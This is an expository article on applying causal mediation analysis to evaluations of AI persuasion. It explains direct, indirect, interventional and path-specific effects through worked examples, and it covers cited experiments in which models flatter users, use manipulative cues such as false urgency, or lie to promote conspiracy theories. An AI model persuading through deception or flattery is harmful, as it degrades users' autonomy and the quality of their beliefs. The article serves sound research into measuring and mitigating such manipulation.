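# Causal mediation analysis of AI persuasion: separating the effect of arguments from the effects of rapport, engagement and trust

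## What a persuasion evaluation measures and what it leaves unexplained

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for working out how a cause brings about its effect. If a clinical trial shows that a drug prevents strokes, researchers can use these methods to try to estimate how much of the benefit came from lower blood pressure and how much came some other way. Researchers studying AI persuasion can similarly ask how much of a change of opinion came from an AI system's arguments and how much came from rapport, engagement or trust.

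Research has well established that conversations with AI change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues, and the average persuasive condition moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points (pp). A figure like this is a total effect, meaning the difference the conversation made through all routes combined. A route is a causal path from the conversation to the opinion, such as one through the user's trust in the AI.

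### The standard experiment

Persuasion studies vary little in design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them, in real time, to a type of conversation. In the treatment conditions, participants typed back and forth with an AI or human persuader for a median of 6 turns (a turn is one message from the participant plus the reply) and 14 minutes. Afterwards, they rated the same stance again.

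The persuasive effect is the average second rating in the treatment group minus the average second rating in a control group. If both groups start at 40, and the treatment group ends at 53 and the control group at 43, the persuasive effect is 10 pp. The treatment group's 13-point rise would overstate the effect, because people may also shift a little when they answer the same question twice. The control group's 3-point rise measures that shift. Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise. Here, 10 pp means an average difference of ten points on the rating scale, not that ten in every hundred people changed sides.

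Dropout can bias this comparison even when participants are randomly assigned. In the 2025 experiments, 1.7% to 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with each missing final rating replaced by the person's first one, and the main results held. Some experiments also ask participants for another rating later. After one month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. In the 2026 work, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over five to ten months.

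The size of the effect depends heavily on the control condition. The 2026 experiments had an active control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Subtracting that group's ratings removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group no AI, only flip cards that favoured one side. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation of at least five turns adds to reading a partisan case, so it excludes part of the arguments' own effect. The choice of comparison also mattered in the 2025 data, where conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 10.51 pp relative to the control group, but only 3.60 pp more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

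The size of the effect also depends on the setting. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since no chatbot can force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The tenfold gap might exist because the topic seldom came up or because people paid little attention to points made in passing, and the two total effects are compatible with either explanation.

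### What randomization settles

Statisticians explain the logic of these experiments with potential outcomes. Every participant has two possible second ratings, the one she would give after the persuasive conversation and the one she would give after the control conversation, and the effect on her is the difference between them. If one participant's ratings would be 62 and 50, and another's 45 and 45, the effects are 12 and 0, and the average effect is 6. Each person has only one of the conversations, so nobody can observe both of her ratings, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect. A coin toss is unrelated to age, party, temperament or any other trait, so the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the treatment group would have averaged after the control conversation. The great strength of this design is that it works without any theory of how persuasion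 happens.

The experiment randomly assigns each participant to a whole conversation, either persuasive or neutral. The two conversations differ in their claims, their tone, how attentive the AI seems to the user and how well they hold the user's interest. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

Asking participants afterwards what they thought of the AI does not solve the problem, because the experiment does not randomize their answers. An agreeable person may both trust the AI more and be easier to persuade. Another person may call the AI trustworthy because it has just convinced them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about their fundraising experiment, in which participants rated the AI above professional canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms in the questionnaire. Participants who felt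 convinced may simply have given higher ratings on every mechanism.

### Two systems with the same score

A standard experiment gives the same score to two systems that each move people 10 percentage points, even if they persuade in different ways. System A might lay out good evidence, which people weigh, with 9 of its points coming from the arguments and 1 from trust. System B might spend most of the conversation agreeing, praising and sympathizing, and then state its conclusion, with 1 point coming from the arguments and 9 from trust. Real effects may not add up so neatly, since trust can make an argument more effective.

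If an operator instructs both systems to argue for something false, System B loses little of its influence, because that influence never depended on the evidence. System A becomes much less persuasive, but only if listeners can tell good evidence from bad. That is a big assumption, because in the 2026 experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Influence through arguments is therefore safer only where the arguments are sound or somebody checks them.

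The remedies also differ. A fact-checker could catch System A's errors but would find little to correct in System B's transcripts. Training a model to flatter less would make System B less persuasive but would have little effect on System A.

The two effects might also differ in how long they last, though this is less certain. The elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory in social psychology, distinguishes opinion change that comes from thinking carefully about arguments from change that comes from cues such as the source's credibility. Psychologists have generally found that the first kind lasts longer. The evidence on AI does not clearly fit this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to evaluate its claims, yet its effects faded no faster than those of human persuaders.

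*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the imagined pair. AI models discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Some models argued against the theory and others for it, with permission to lie. Both kinds of conversation shifted belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose AI promoted the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI. This does not show that trust made the false arguments persuasive, because the higher trust may have been a result of the persuasion. When the researchers instructed the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that false or misleading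 content had accounted for much of the persuasion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits "persuasion" to reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The experiments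 fit the wider usage because a 0–100 scale registers change from either rational persuasion or manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues build on the 2024 definitions and add a condition about the listener. In rational persuasion, they write, a person changes her mind only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. A transcript alone cannot show whether this condition was met, because the condition concerns how the person was persuaded. For example, a message may contain an appeal to guilt and still persuade through the facts it also includes.

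Both groups of researchers also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever she ends up believing. Outcome harm comes from the resulting belief or action. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation that fails to change anyone's mind causes process harm without outcome harm.

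In practice, the two kinds of influence are hard to separate, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. Trust and rapport are particularly hard to classify because they make people both more receptive to good arguments and easier to manipulate. Under these definitions, finding that most of an effect passed through trust would not be enough to show manipulation.

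In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used the frequency of eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, as a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. More frequent cues did not reliably go with larger changes. They called the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest and manipulative elements of a conversation may both have contributed to the change. Mediation analysis is meant to estimate how much each contributed.

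Some developers and rules already call for assessments of manipulation. Google DeepMind published results on harmful manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro in the model card and in a November 2025 report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. In the European Union, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, and Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that both define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But the 2023 wording of the ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, also includes a mechanism, in which the technique distorts behaviour by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. A total effect cannot show whether that happened in a given case, because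 it does not separate the ways a technique can change behaviour.

### Mediators and routes

Researchers have mostly not collected the data needed to explain how AI persuasion works. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human communicators. The average standardized difference was close to zero (0.02). Newer experiments have superseded that result, but the paper's point about method has held up better, which is that the studies almost exclusively reported outcomes such as attitude change, intention and compliance, and did not measure the psychological processes behind them. Hölbling and colleagues add that different processes can produce similar outcomes but differ in how long their effects last, how well those effects carry over to other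 contexts, and what unintended effects they have.

Seven studies are little evidence on which to judge a field, and the search ended in May 2025. More recent work does somewhat better. In the 2026 experiments, participants gave seven ratings of their conversation partner, including how strong the arguments were, how much they had learned, whether they felt understood and whether they enjoyed the exchange.

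Each of these is a candidate mediator. A mediator is something that the conversation changes and that in turn changes the attitude. If a charming AI raises enjoyment but enjoyment has no influence on opinions about housing policy, enjoyment is not a mediator. Age is not a mediator either, because a conversation can't change it, though it may well influence the opinion.

The effect of a conversation on an attitude can be drawn as a diagram, with "conversation" on the left, "attitude" on the right, and "arguments" and "trust" between them. Arrows run from the conversation to arguments and to trust, and from each of these to the attitude. A fifth arrow runs straight from the conversation to the attitude and represents every route not drawn separately, such as rapport or engagement. The total effect is the combined effect through all of these routes.

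A single label in a causal diagram, such as "arguments", can cover several routes. In the 2026 experiments, the persuaders who made more fact-checkable claims changed more minds, but Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not show why. Each claim may add a little. More claims may raise the chance that a listener meets the one argument that persuades them. Or a long list of claims may simply look like a strong case. If so, the claims work as a cue, and "arguments" is a misleading label for the route.

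Mediators also have potential outcomes. Suppose a participant's trust in the AI would be 70 after the persuasive conversation and 50 after the neutral one. Measuring what trust contributed requires knowing how she would rate the policy after the persuasive conversation if her trust had stayed at 50. She never gives that rating, because her trust would be 70 after the persuasive conversation and she wouldn't hear the case for the policy in the neutral one.

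## Choosing which effect to estimate

Several effects could each be reported as the share of an AI's persuasion that came from rapport. For the same conversation, they can equal 18%, 36% or 64% of the total effect, even when the data and arithmetic are correct. An evaluator has to choose among them before the experiment, because different effects require different measurements and assumptions.

### Four effects in one example

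T is 1 for the persuasive conversation and 0 for the neutral conversation given to an active control group. M is the mediator, here a participant's rapport with the AI on a scale from 0 to 10, and Y is her attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. M(1) is the rapport she would feel after the persuasive conversation, and M(0) is the rapport she would feel after the neutral one. Y(t, m) is the attitude she would report after conversation t if her rapport were m. So Y(1, M(0)) is her attitude after the persuasive conversation if her rapport were at the level the neutral conversation would have produced. E is the average over participants.

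Suppose, purely for illustration, that every participant follows two equations:

M = 3 + 2T

Y = 40 + 4T + M + TM

Rapport is then 3 after the neutral conversation and 5 after the persuasive one. The last term, TM, is an interaction, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. A point of rapport is worth 1 point of attitude after the neutral conversation and 2 points after the persuasive one, perhaps because people listen more openly to a case when they like whoever is making it. The equations give these attitudes:

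| | Rapport 0 | Rapport 3 | Rapport 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation (T = 0) | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| Persuasive conversation (T = 1) | 44 | 50 | 54 |

"How far does the conversation move people?" is a question about the total effect:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] = 54 − 43 = 11

"Would the AI still persuade if rapport were held low?" is a question about a controlled direct effect, which compares the two conversations with everyone's rapport fixed at one chosen value m:

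CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

With rapport fixed at 0, the controlled direct effect is 44 − 40 = 4. The other 7 points of the total effect are the eliminated effect. Both numbers depend on the value chosen for rapport. With rapport fixed at 3, the controlled direct effect is 7 and the eliminated effect is 4. With rapport fixed at 8, the controlled direct effect is 12, which is more than the total effect, and the eliminated effect is −1. A controlled direct effect therefore means little unless the researchers state the level of rapport they chose.

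"How much of the shift came through rapport?" is about what happened when nobody fixed anything. The natural indirect effect keeps everyone in the persuasive conversation and changes only their rapport, from the value each person would have had after the neutral conversation to the value she has after the persuasive one:

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] = 54 − 50 = 4

The natural direct effect is what the conversation would do if each person's rapport stayed at its control value:

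NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] = 50 − 43 = 7

Together they make up the total of 11.

The natural direct effect is useful for predicting how well a treatment would work if one of its side effects were removed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which in turn changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to remove the side effect wants to know how well the drug would work afterwards. Patients would still take differing amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so the controlled direct effect, which fixes everyone at the same dose, would not help. The manufacturer needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when each patient takes the aspirin she would have taken without the drug. A developer who retrains a persuasive model to build no more rapport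 than a neutral chatbot also needs the natural direct effect. Users would still feel 3 points of rapport, and 7 points of persuasion would remain. If the developer could somehow stop users from feeling any rapport, 4 points would remain.

Authors define "natural indirect effect" differently. Pearl keeps everyone in the control condition and changes only the mediator, which in the example gives E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] = 45 − 43 = 2. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, follows the now common practice of keeping everyone in the treatment condition, which gives 4. Both versions are legitimate, but Pearl's 2 and the natural direct effect of 7 do not add up to the total effect of 11. To give that total, Pearl's 2 must be added to the direct effect at the higher level of rapport, 54 − 45 = 9.

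### Why the shares disagree

As shares of the total effect, an indirect effect of 4 is 36%, an indirect effect of 2 is 18%, and the eliminated effect of 7 is 64%. The interaction causes the disagreement. The 11 points consist of four parts:

- 4 points that the persuasive conversation would produce even at zero rapport;
- 3 points that arise because the case works better on people with some rapport, and people would have had 3 points of rapport anyway;
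- 2 points that arise because the conversation adds 2 points of rapport, which make the case work better still;
- 2 points that the added rapport would have been worth even without a persuasive case.

The indirect effect in the neutral condition includes only the last part. The indirect effect in the persuasive condition also includes the extra force that the added rapport gives to the case, so it equals 4. The eliminated effect includes everything except the 4 points that need no rapport. Without the TM term in the second equation, the total effect would be 6 and all three measures would equal 2. Miles proves more generally that the indirect effect in the treatment condition equals the eliminated effect, whatever level the mediator is fixed at, if the treatment and the mediator do not interact on average among people with the same background and the same control value of the mediator.

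The eliminated effect includes the 3 points from rapport that people would have had anyway. Suppose the persuasive AI built no extra rapport, so that M was 3 after both conversations. The total effect would be 50 − 43 = 7, and fixing rapport at 0 would still cut it to 4. The eliminated effect would be 3 although none of the total effect had passed through rapport. Miles rejects the eliminated effect as a measure of mediation because it combines mediation and interaction without separating them. A safety team deciding whether to restrict rapport still needs this number, because it shows how much persuasion the restriction would remove.

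Percentages can also mislead when effects work in opposite directions. If a conversation gained 6 points through rapport and lost 4 because its pushy arguments annoyed people, the total effect would be 2 points and rapport's share would be 300%. Shares are hard to estimate precisely, too, even in large medical trials. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction*, a 2026 analysis of a trial of the weight-loss drug, estimated how much of the drug's protection against heart attacks and similar events passed through groups of risk factors. Blood sugar, inflammation, blood pressure and cholesterol together accounted for 46%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6% to 161%. Adding body weight and waist circumference lowered the estimate to 31%, though one would expect a larger group to account for more. With intervals this wide, the drop could easily be noise. The researchers also published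 each share calculated in the reverse direction, which is good practice. For persuasion, reporting an effect in points, with the condition named, is safer than reporting a percentage.

### A combination that no experiment can observe

Both natural effects depend on Y(1, M(0)), a rating that no participant gives. In the example, its value, 50, comes from the equations. Pearl, drawing on earlier work by Robins and Greenland, points out that to find it in real people, researchers would need to test the same people under both conditions. Giving a participant one conversation after the other is a poor substitute, because the first may change how she responds to the second.

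Controlling her rapport would not be enough either. An experimenter who could set it to 3 would observe Y(1, 3) but would not know whether she would have reached 3 after the neutral conversation. In the example, everyone's M(0) is 3, so the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at 3. But M(0) varies among real people. Some would warm to any chatbot, and they may also be the people a persuasive chatbot moves most.

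Most estimates of indirect effects rely on an assumption called sequential ignorability. Part of it is that, among people with the same measured background, the rapport someone would feel after the neutral conversation is unrelated to how they would respond to the persuasive conversation at any given level of rapport. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links what one person would do in two situations that exclude each other. No experiment can refute it. A controlled direct effect does not need this assumption, because an experiment that could fix the mediator at m could observe Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) in different people.

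The cross-world assumption fails when the conversation changes something that influences both the mediator and the attitude. Engagement is an obvious candidate, because a persuasive conversation may hold people's attention better than small talk, and attentive people may both feel more rapport and take in more of the arguments. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024) explain in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* that researchers then cannot determine the natural effects of rapport from data without further assumptions about the form of the relationships, even if they measured engagement perfectly. Yu and colleagues add that researchers cannot rule out such confounders in most empirical work.

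### Interventional effects

In 2014 VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed a substitute that survives this kind of confounding as long as researchers measure the confounder. It replaces each participant's own M(0) with a random draw from the rapport that people with her background characteristics would feel after the neutral conversation. If G(0) is that draw and G(1) the corresponding draw for the persuasive conversation, the interventional indirect effect is

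E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that natural effects are defined first for individuals, whereas interventional effects are defined first for subpopulations that share the same background. Estimating an interventional effect therefore doesn't require knowing how much rapport a particular person would have felt in a conversation she never had, because the control group shows how rapport is distributed after the neutral conversation. In the two equations, everyone within a condition has the same rapport, so the interventional and natural effects are both 4.

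Miles objects that the interventional effect can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect. In a different hypothetical group of participants, the persuasive conversation raises rapport from 3 to 5 for half of them, but their attitudes do not depend on rapport. The other half feel a rapport of 3 after either conversation, though each extra point would raise their attitude by 2. The persuasive conversation changes no one's attitude through rapport, so the natural indirect effect is 0.

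The random draws change this because they can assign one half's added rapport to the other half. After the persuasive conversation, half the participants have a rapport of 5 and half have 3, so a draw averages 4. A draw from the neutral conversation is always 3. The average difference of one point raises attitudes by 2 points among people whose attitudes depend on rapport, so the interventional indirect effect, averaged over everyone, is 1.

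If researchers had measured before the conversation which half each person belonged to, they could draw within each half, and the false effect would disappear. But the halves may differ in something that the conversation changes, such as engagement, and Miles shows that drawing within levels of such a factor does not solve the problem. In Miles's counterexample, which has a yes-or-no outcome, the false effect can come close to 25 percentage points in either direction.

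VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated the objection but thought it would matter only in "extremely unusual settings", because it requires that the mediator have no effect on any of the people in whom it changes. Miles answers that researchers who rule this out are adding an assumption, and that even under that assumption the interventional effect may have the wrong sign. For rapport, such complete separation does seem far-fetched, but partial separation seems plausible. People who love arguing about politics might build rapport with a combative AI but hardly let their liking for it influence their opinions. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a mediator with two levels, the gap between the natural and interventional indirect effects equals the covariance between how much each person's mediator changes and how much the mediator influences that person. In their simulations, the two effects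 sometimes had opposite signs.

Yu and colleagues also offer a partial test of whether interventional effects differ from natural ones. The interventional direct and indirect effects add up to an interventional total, which researchers can compare with the actual total effect. If the totals differ, at least one of the interventional effects differs from its natural counterpart. Equal totals don't show that the effects match, because two differences may cancel out. In data from a US experiment with housing vouchers, the estimated total effect on mental health was 0.084, while the interventional total was only 0.002. Yu and colleagues call these estimates purely illustrative, but the gap is large. They also cite a review of 16 applied studies, none of which clearly distinguished interventional from natural effects.

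An interventional effect is still a sound answer to a policy question, and a regulator might well want to know it. It compares two worlds in which everyone has the persuasive conversation, but rapport follows the distribution produced by a persuasive AI in one and by a neutral AI in the other. With several mediators, there is also an effect that runs through their dependence on one another, which is close to zero when they are independent. *Understanding how digital mental health interventions can be optimised*, an analysis of trials of a digital mental health programme, includes this effect as a separate term.

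### The order of causes in a conversation

In a real conversation rapport is one mediator among many, and the order in which mediators influence one another determines which of their effects researchers can estimate. For AI persuasion, a reasonable order is:

instructions to the AI → features of its messages → the listener's perceptions → attitude

The instructions might be to argue for a policy, perhaps with a particular strategy. They change features of the model's messages, such as claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims), praise and false urgency. The messages affect how strong the listener finds the case, how much she trusts the AI and whether she feels understood, and these perceptions influence her attitude. She never sees the instructions, so they can affect her only through the messages.

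The meaning of an effect depends on which stage the evaluator measures. Claim density is a feature of the messages, and an effect through it includes any persuasion that happens because the claims increased trust. If an impressive list of facts makes a listener trust the AI, and that trust changes her mind, the whole change counts as an effect of claims. Trust is a perception, and an effect through it includes the effects of both trust the AI earned with good evidence and trust it won by flattery. An evaluator testing whether the arguments persuaded people could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same conversations, depending on whether she measured claim density or trust.

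Perceptions also influence one another. Good arguments probably raise trust, and trust probably makes arguments seem better. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants whose AI promoted the conspiracy rated it as both more informative and more trustworthy, which fits influence in either direction. Standard causal diagrams do not allow such a loop, but the loop disappears when the diagram shows each perception separately at each point in time. Trust after the second message affects how convincing the third seems, which affects trust after that. A single questionnaire at the end of the conversation measures only the final level of each perception.

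### Routes that data cannot separate

Some routes cannot be separated even when the order of the mediators is known. Suppose that perceived argument strength (A) influences trust (B), but not the reverse. The conversation can then affect the attitude by four routes: through A alone, through B alone, through A and then B, and through neither. The effect along a chosen route, or set of routes, is called a path-specific effect. Pearl defined such effects by letting the treatment act along the chosen arrows in the causal diagram while every other arrow behaves as it would in the control condition.

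Pearl left open which of these effects researchers can determine from data, a problem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) solved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Researchers cannot determine an effect if the treatment influences some variable that then affects the outcome along both a chosen route and an excluded one. In the paper's example, the AIDS drug AZT causes pneumonia and headaches, which patients treat with antibiotics and painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through the antibiotics, so researchers cannot determine what effect AZT would have if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. They can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

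In a conversation, perceived argument strength plays the part of pneumonia, because it influences the attitude both directly and through trust. If researchers have measured all the other common causes, they can estimate:

- the effect through neither A nor B;
- the effect through trust alone;
- everything that passes through perceived arguments, whether or not it goes on to trust.

Researchers cannot estimate the effect through arguments alone, or the effect through arguments and then trust, without stronger assumptions. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms this. The same limit applies to the whole effect through trust, because part of it passes through the arguments first. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) makes this point about later mediators in general.

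The notation shows where the difficulty lies. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) defines the effect through the later mediator alone. For trust, with B(t, a) as the trust that a listener would feel after conversation t if she perceived the arguments as a, it is

E[Y(0, A(0), B(1, A(0)))] − E[Y(0, A(0), B(0, A(0)))]

The previous effect involves only A(0), so it requires just one perception of the arguments per listener. The effect through arguments alone is defined using Y(0, A(1), B(0, A(0))), which requires two. The listener's attitude, Y, responds to the arguments as she would perceive them after the persuasive conversation, A(1), while her trust, B, responds to them as she would perceive them after the neutral one, A(0). Statisticians call a variable like A a recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with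 Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that such a variable behaves as if the treatment were active for one route and then "changes the story" for another.

An invented case shows why more data would not help. After the neutral conversation 25% of participants find the case for a policy strong, and after the persuasive one 75% do. Trust is high exactly when the case seems strong. The attitude is 40, or 48 if the case seems strong and trust is high. Average attitudes are therefore 42 and 46, a total effect of 4. Two explanations fit these figures:

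- The conversation wins over half the participants and puts nobody off. A quarter find the case strong after either conversation.
- The conversation wins over everyone who would otherwise have found the case weak, and puts off the quarter who would have found it strong.

Suppose participants found the case as strong as they do after the persuasive conversation but kept the level of trust they have after the neutral one. Under the first explanation, a quarter of them would both find the case strong and have high trust. The average attitude would be 42, so arguments alone would contribute 0 points and arguments acting through trust would contribute 4. Under the second explanation, nobody would both find the case strong and have high trust. The average would be 40, so arguments alone would contribute −2 points and arguments acting through trust would contribute 6. An experimenter who could set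 trust and perceived strength at will would get the same results under both explanations.

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, suggest a sensitivity analysis for the unknown correlation between a person's two potential values of the earlier mediator. They vary this correlation from 0 to 1 and see how much the estimates change. They also show that with two ordered mediators, each of the four path-specific effects has eight versions, and there are 24 ways to choose one version of each so that they add up to the total effect.

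In Daniel and colleagues' data on 1,275 Russian men, the choice of effect made little difference. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg, and the estimates for all eight versions of the effect through a liver enzyme alone fell between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg. The results barely changed with the value assumed for the unknown correlation. There was only weak evidence of interactions in these data. The choice is likely to matter more for arguments and trust, because the usual concern about trust is that it makes arguments more effective, which is an interaction.

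### When to treat several mediators as one

If researchers cannot tell whether arguments or trust came first, or believe that each influenced the other, they should generally estimate one joint effect. This is how much attitudes would change if arguments and trust, treated as a single mediator, both moved from their control values to their treatment values. The order of the two then doesn't matter, but the joint mediator has to be complete. If the conversation also changes engagement, and engagement influences both trust and attitudes, the joint mediator must include engagement too.

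A joint effect loses the distinction that motivated the analysis. If all the persuasion passes through the group of mediators, the joint effect can't distinguish an AI that persuades with evidence from one that persuades with flattery. When the order of the mediators is known, a three-way split keeps more detail: everything through perceived arguments, the effect through trust alone, and the remainder. This split counts trust that rests on good arguments as part of the arguments' effect, which seems fair. If trust came first, the same reasoning would credit trust with the effect of arguments that seemed good only because the listener liked the AI. An analyst who is unsure of the order can calculate the split both ways. If the results differ widely, only the joint effect is worth reporting.

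Researchers can also choose mediators that do not influence one another. Daniel and colleagues show that the effect along every route can then be identified, given their other assumptions, and that the number of possible decompositions falls from 24 to 6. Features of the AI's messages come closer to meeting this condition than a listener's perceptions do, especially if the experimenter controls those features. Even so, a model that makes more claims may have less room for warmth, and its later messages respond to what the listener writes.

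The table below matches common questions to effects, with values from the two equations where they apply.

| Evaluator's question | Effect to estimate | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the conversation move people? | Total effect | 11 |
| Would the AI still persuade if nobody felt any rapport? | Controlled direct effect at rapport 0 | 4 |
| How much persuasion would disappear if nobody felt any rapport? | Eliminated effect at rapport 0 | 7 |
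| How much of the shift came through rapport? | Natural indirect effect | 4, or 2 if taken in the neutral condition |
| How much would remain if the AI built no more rapport than a neutral chatbot? | Natural direct effect | 7 |
| After persuasive conversations, how much higher are attitudes with the spread of rapport those produce than with the spread neutral ones produce? | Interventional indirect effect | 4 |
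| How much came through trust that did not depend on the arguments? | Path-specific effect through trust alone, if arguments come first | – |
| How much came through arguments and trust together? | Joint natural indirect effect | – |

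## Measuring arguments, rapport, engagement and trust

Evaluators can measure a mediator from the transcript, from a questionnaire or from the participant's behaviour, and these sources often disagree. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their model to advocate one side of a public policy, but participants tended to agree that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective. Their average rating was 3.70 out of 5 when the model had no instructions to use manipulative cues and 3.50 when it did. An evaluator with only the questionnaire would think the AI had been fairly even-handed.

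### What the AI did, what the listener felt and how she behaved

| Route | In the AI's messages | In the listener's answers | In the listener's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Number of checkable claims, their accuracy, whether the reasons support the conclusion | Perceived strength of the case, sense of having learned something | Counterarguments, score on a short factual quiz |
| Rapport | Praise, sympathy, agreement, warm phrasing | Feeling understood, liking the AI | Personal disclosures, friendly remarks |
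| Engagement | Questions, replies that take up her points | Enjoyment, attention | Turns, words typed, time spent |
| Trust | Cited sources, admissions of uncertainty, claims of expertise | Belief that the AI is accurate and means well | Checking a claim, acting on advice |

A developer who wants to know what to change in a model needs the first column, because training and prompts act on messages. Message features also have the practical advantage of existing before the listener gives her final rating. An evaluator who wants to know whether she was weighing reasons or relying on her liking for the AI also needs the second column, because the same message can seem warm to one person and patronizing to another.

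The measures in different columns are poor substitutes for one another. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Asking people how much they learned therefore measures a feeling, and a factual quiz is needed to find out whether they know more than before.

Behaviour is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the 2025 experiments, participants stayed for seven turns on average, even though they could leave after two and still collect their fixed fee. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign of engagement, but someone who disagrees with everything may also talk for a long time, and time spent depends partly on how much the AI writes. Coding each of the participant's messages as agreement, question or counterargument helps to distinguish interest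 from resistance.

### A set of questions

The questions below cover all four routes and use a scale from 0 to 100. Several are adapted from the experiments described here, but the full set would need piloting.

| Question | What it measures | Can people who had no conversation answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How strong are the reasons for this policy? | Arguments | Yes |
| How well informed do you feel about this policy? | Arguments | Yes |
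| How strong were the reasons the AI gave? | Arguments | No |
| How well did the AI understand what you think and why? | Rapport | No |
| How much did you like the AI? | Rapport | No |
| How much did you want the conversation to continue? | Engagement | No |
| How often did your mind wander while you were talking? | Engagement (reversed) | No |
| If an AI chatbot told you a fact about this policy, how likely would you be to believe it without checking? | Trust in accuracy | Yes |
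| How much did the AI want to help you reach your own decision? | Trust in motives | No |
| How often did you think of reasons why the AI was wrong? | Counterarguing | No |
| How easy were the AI's messages to read? | Check for halo effects | No |

Researchers can also usefully ask participants to explain in their own words what, if anything, changed their view, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. People are not always right about why they changed their minds, but if an answer names a specific fact, researchers can check it against the transcript.

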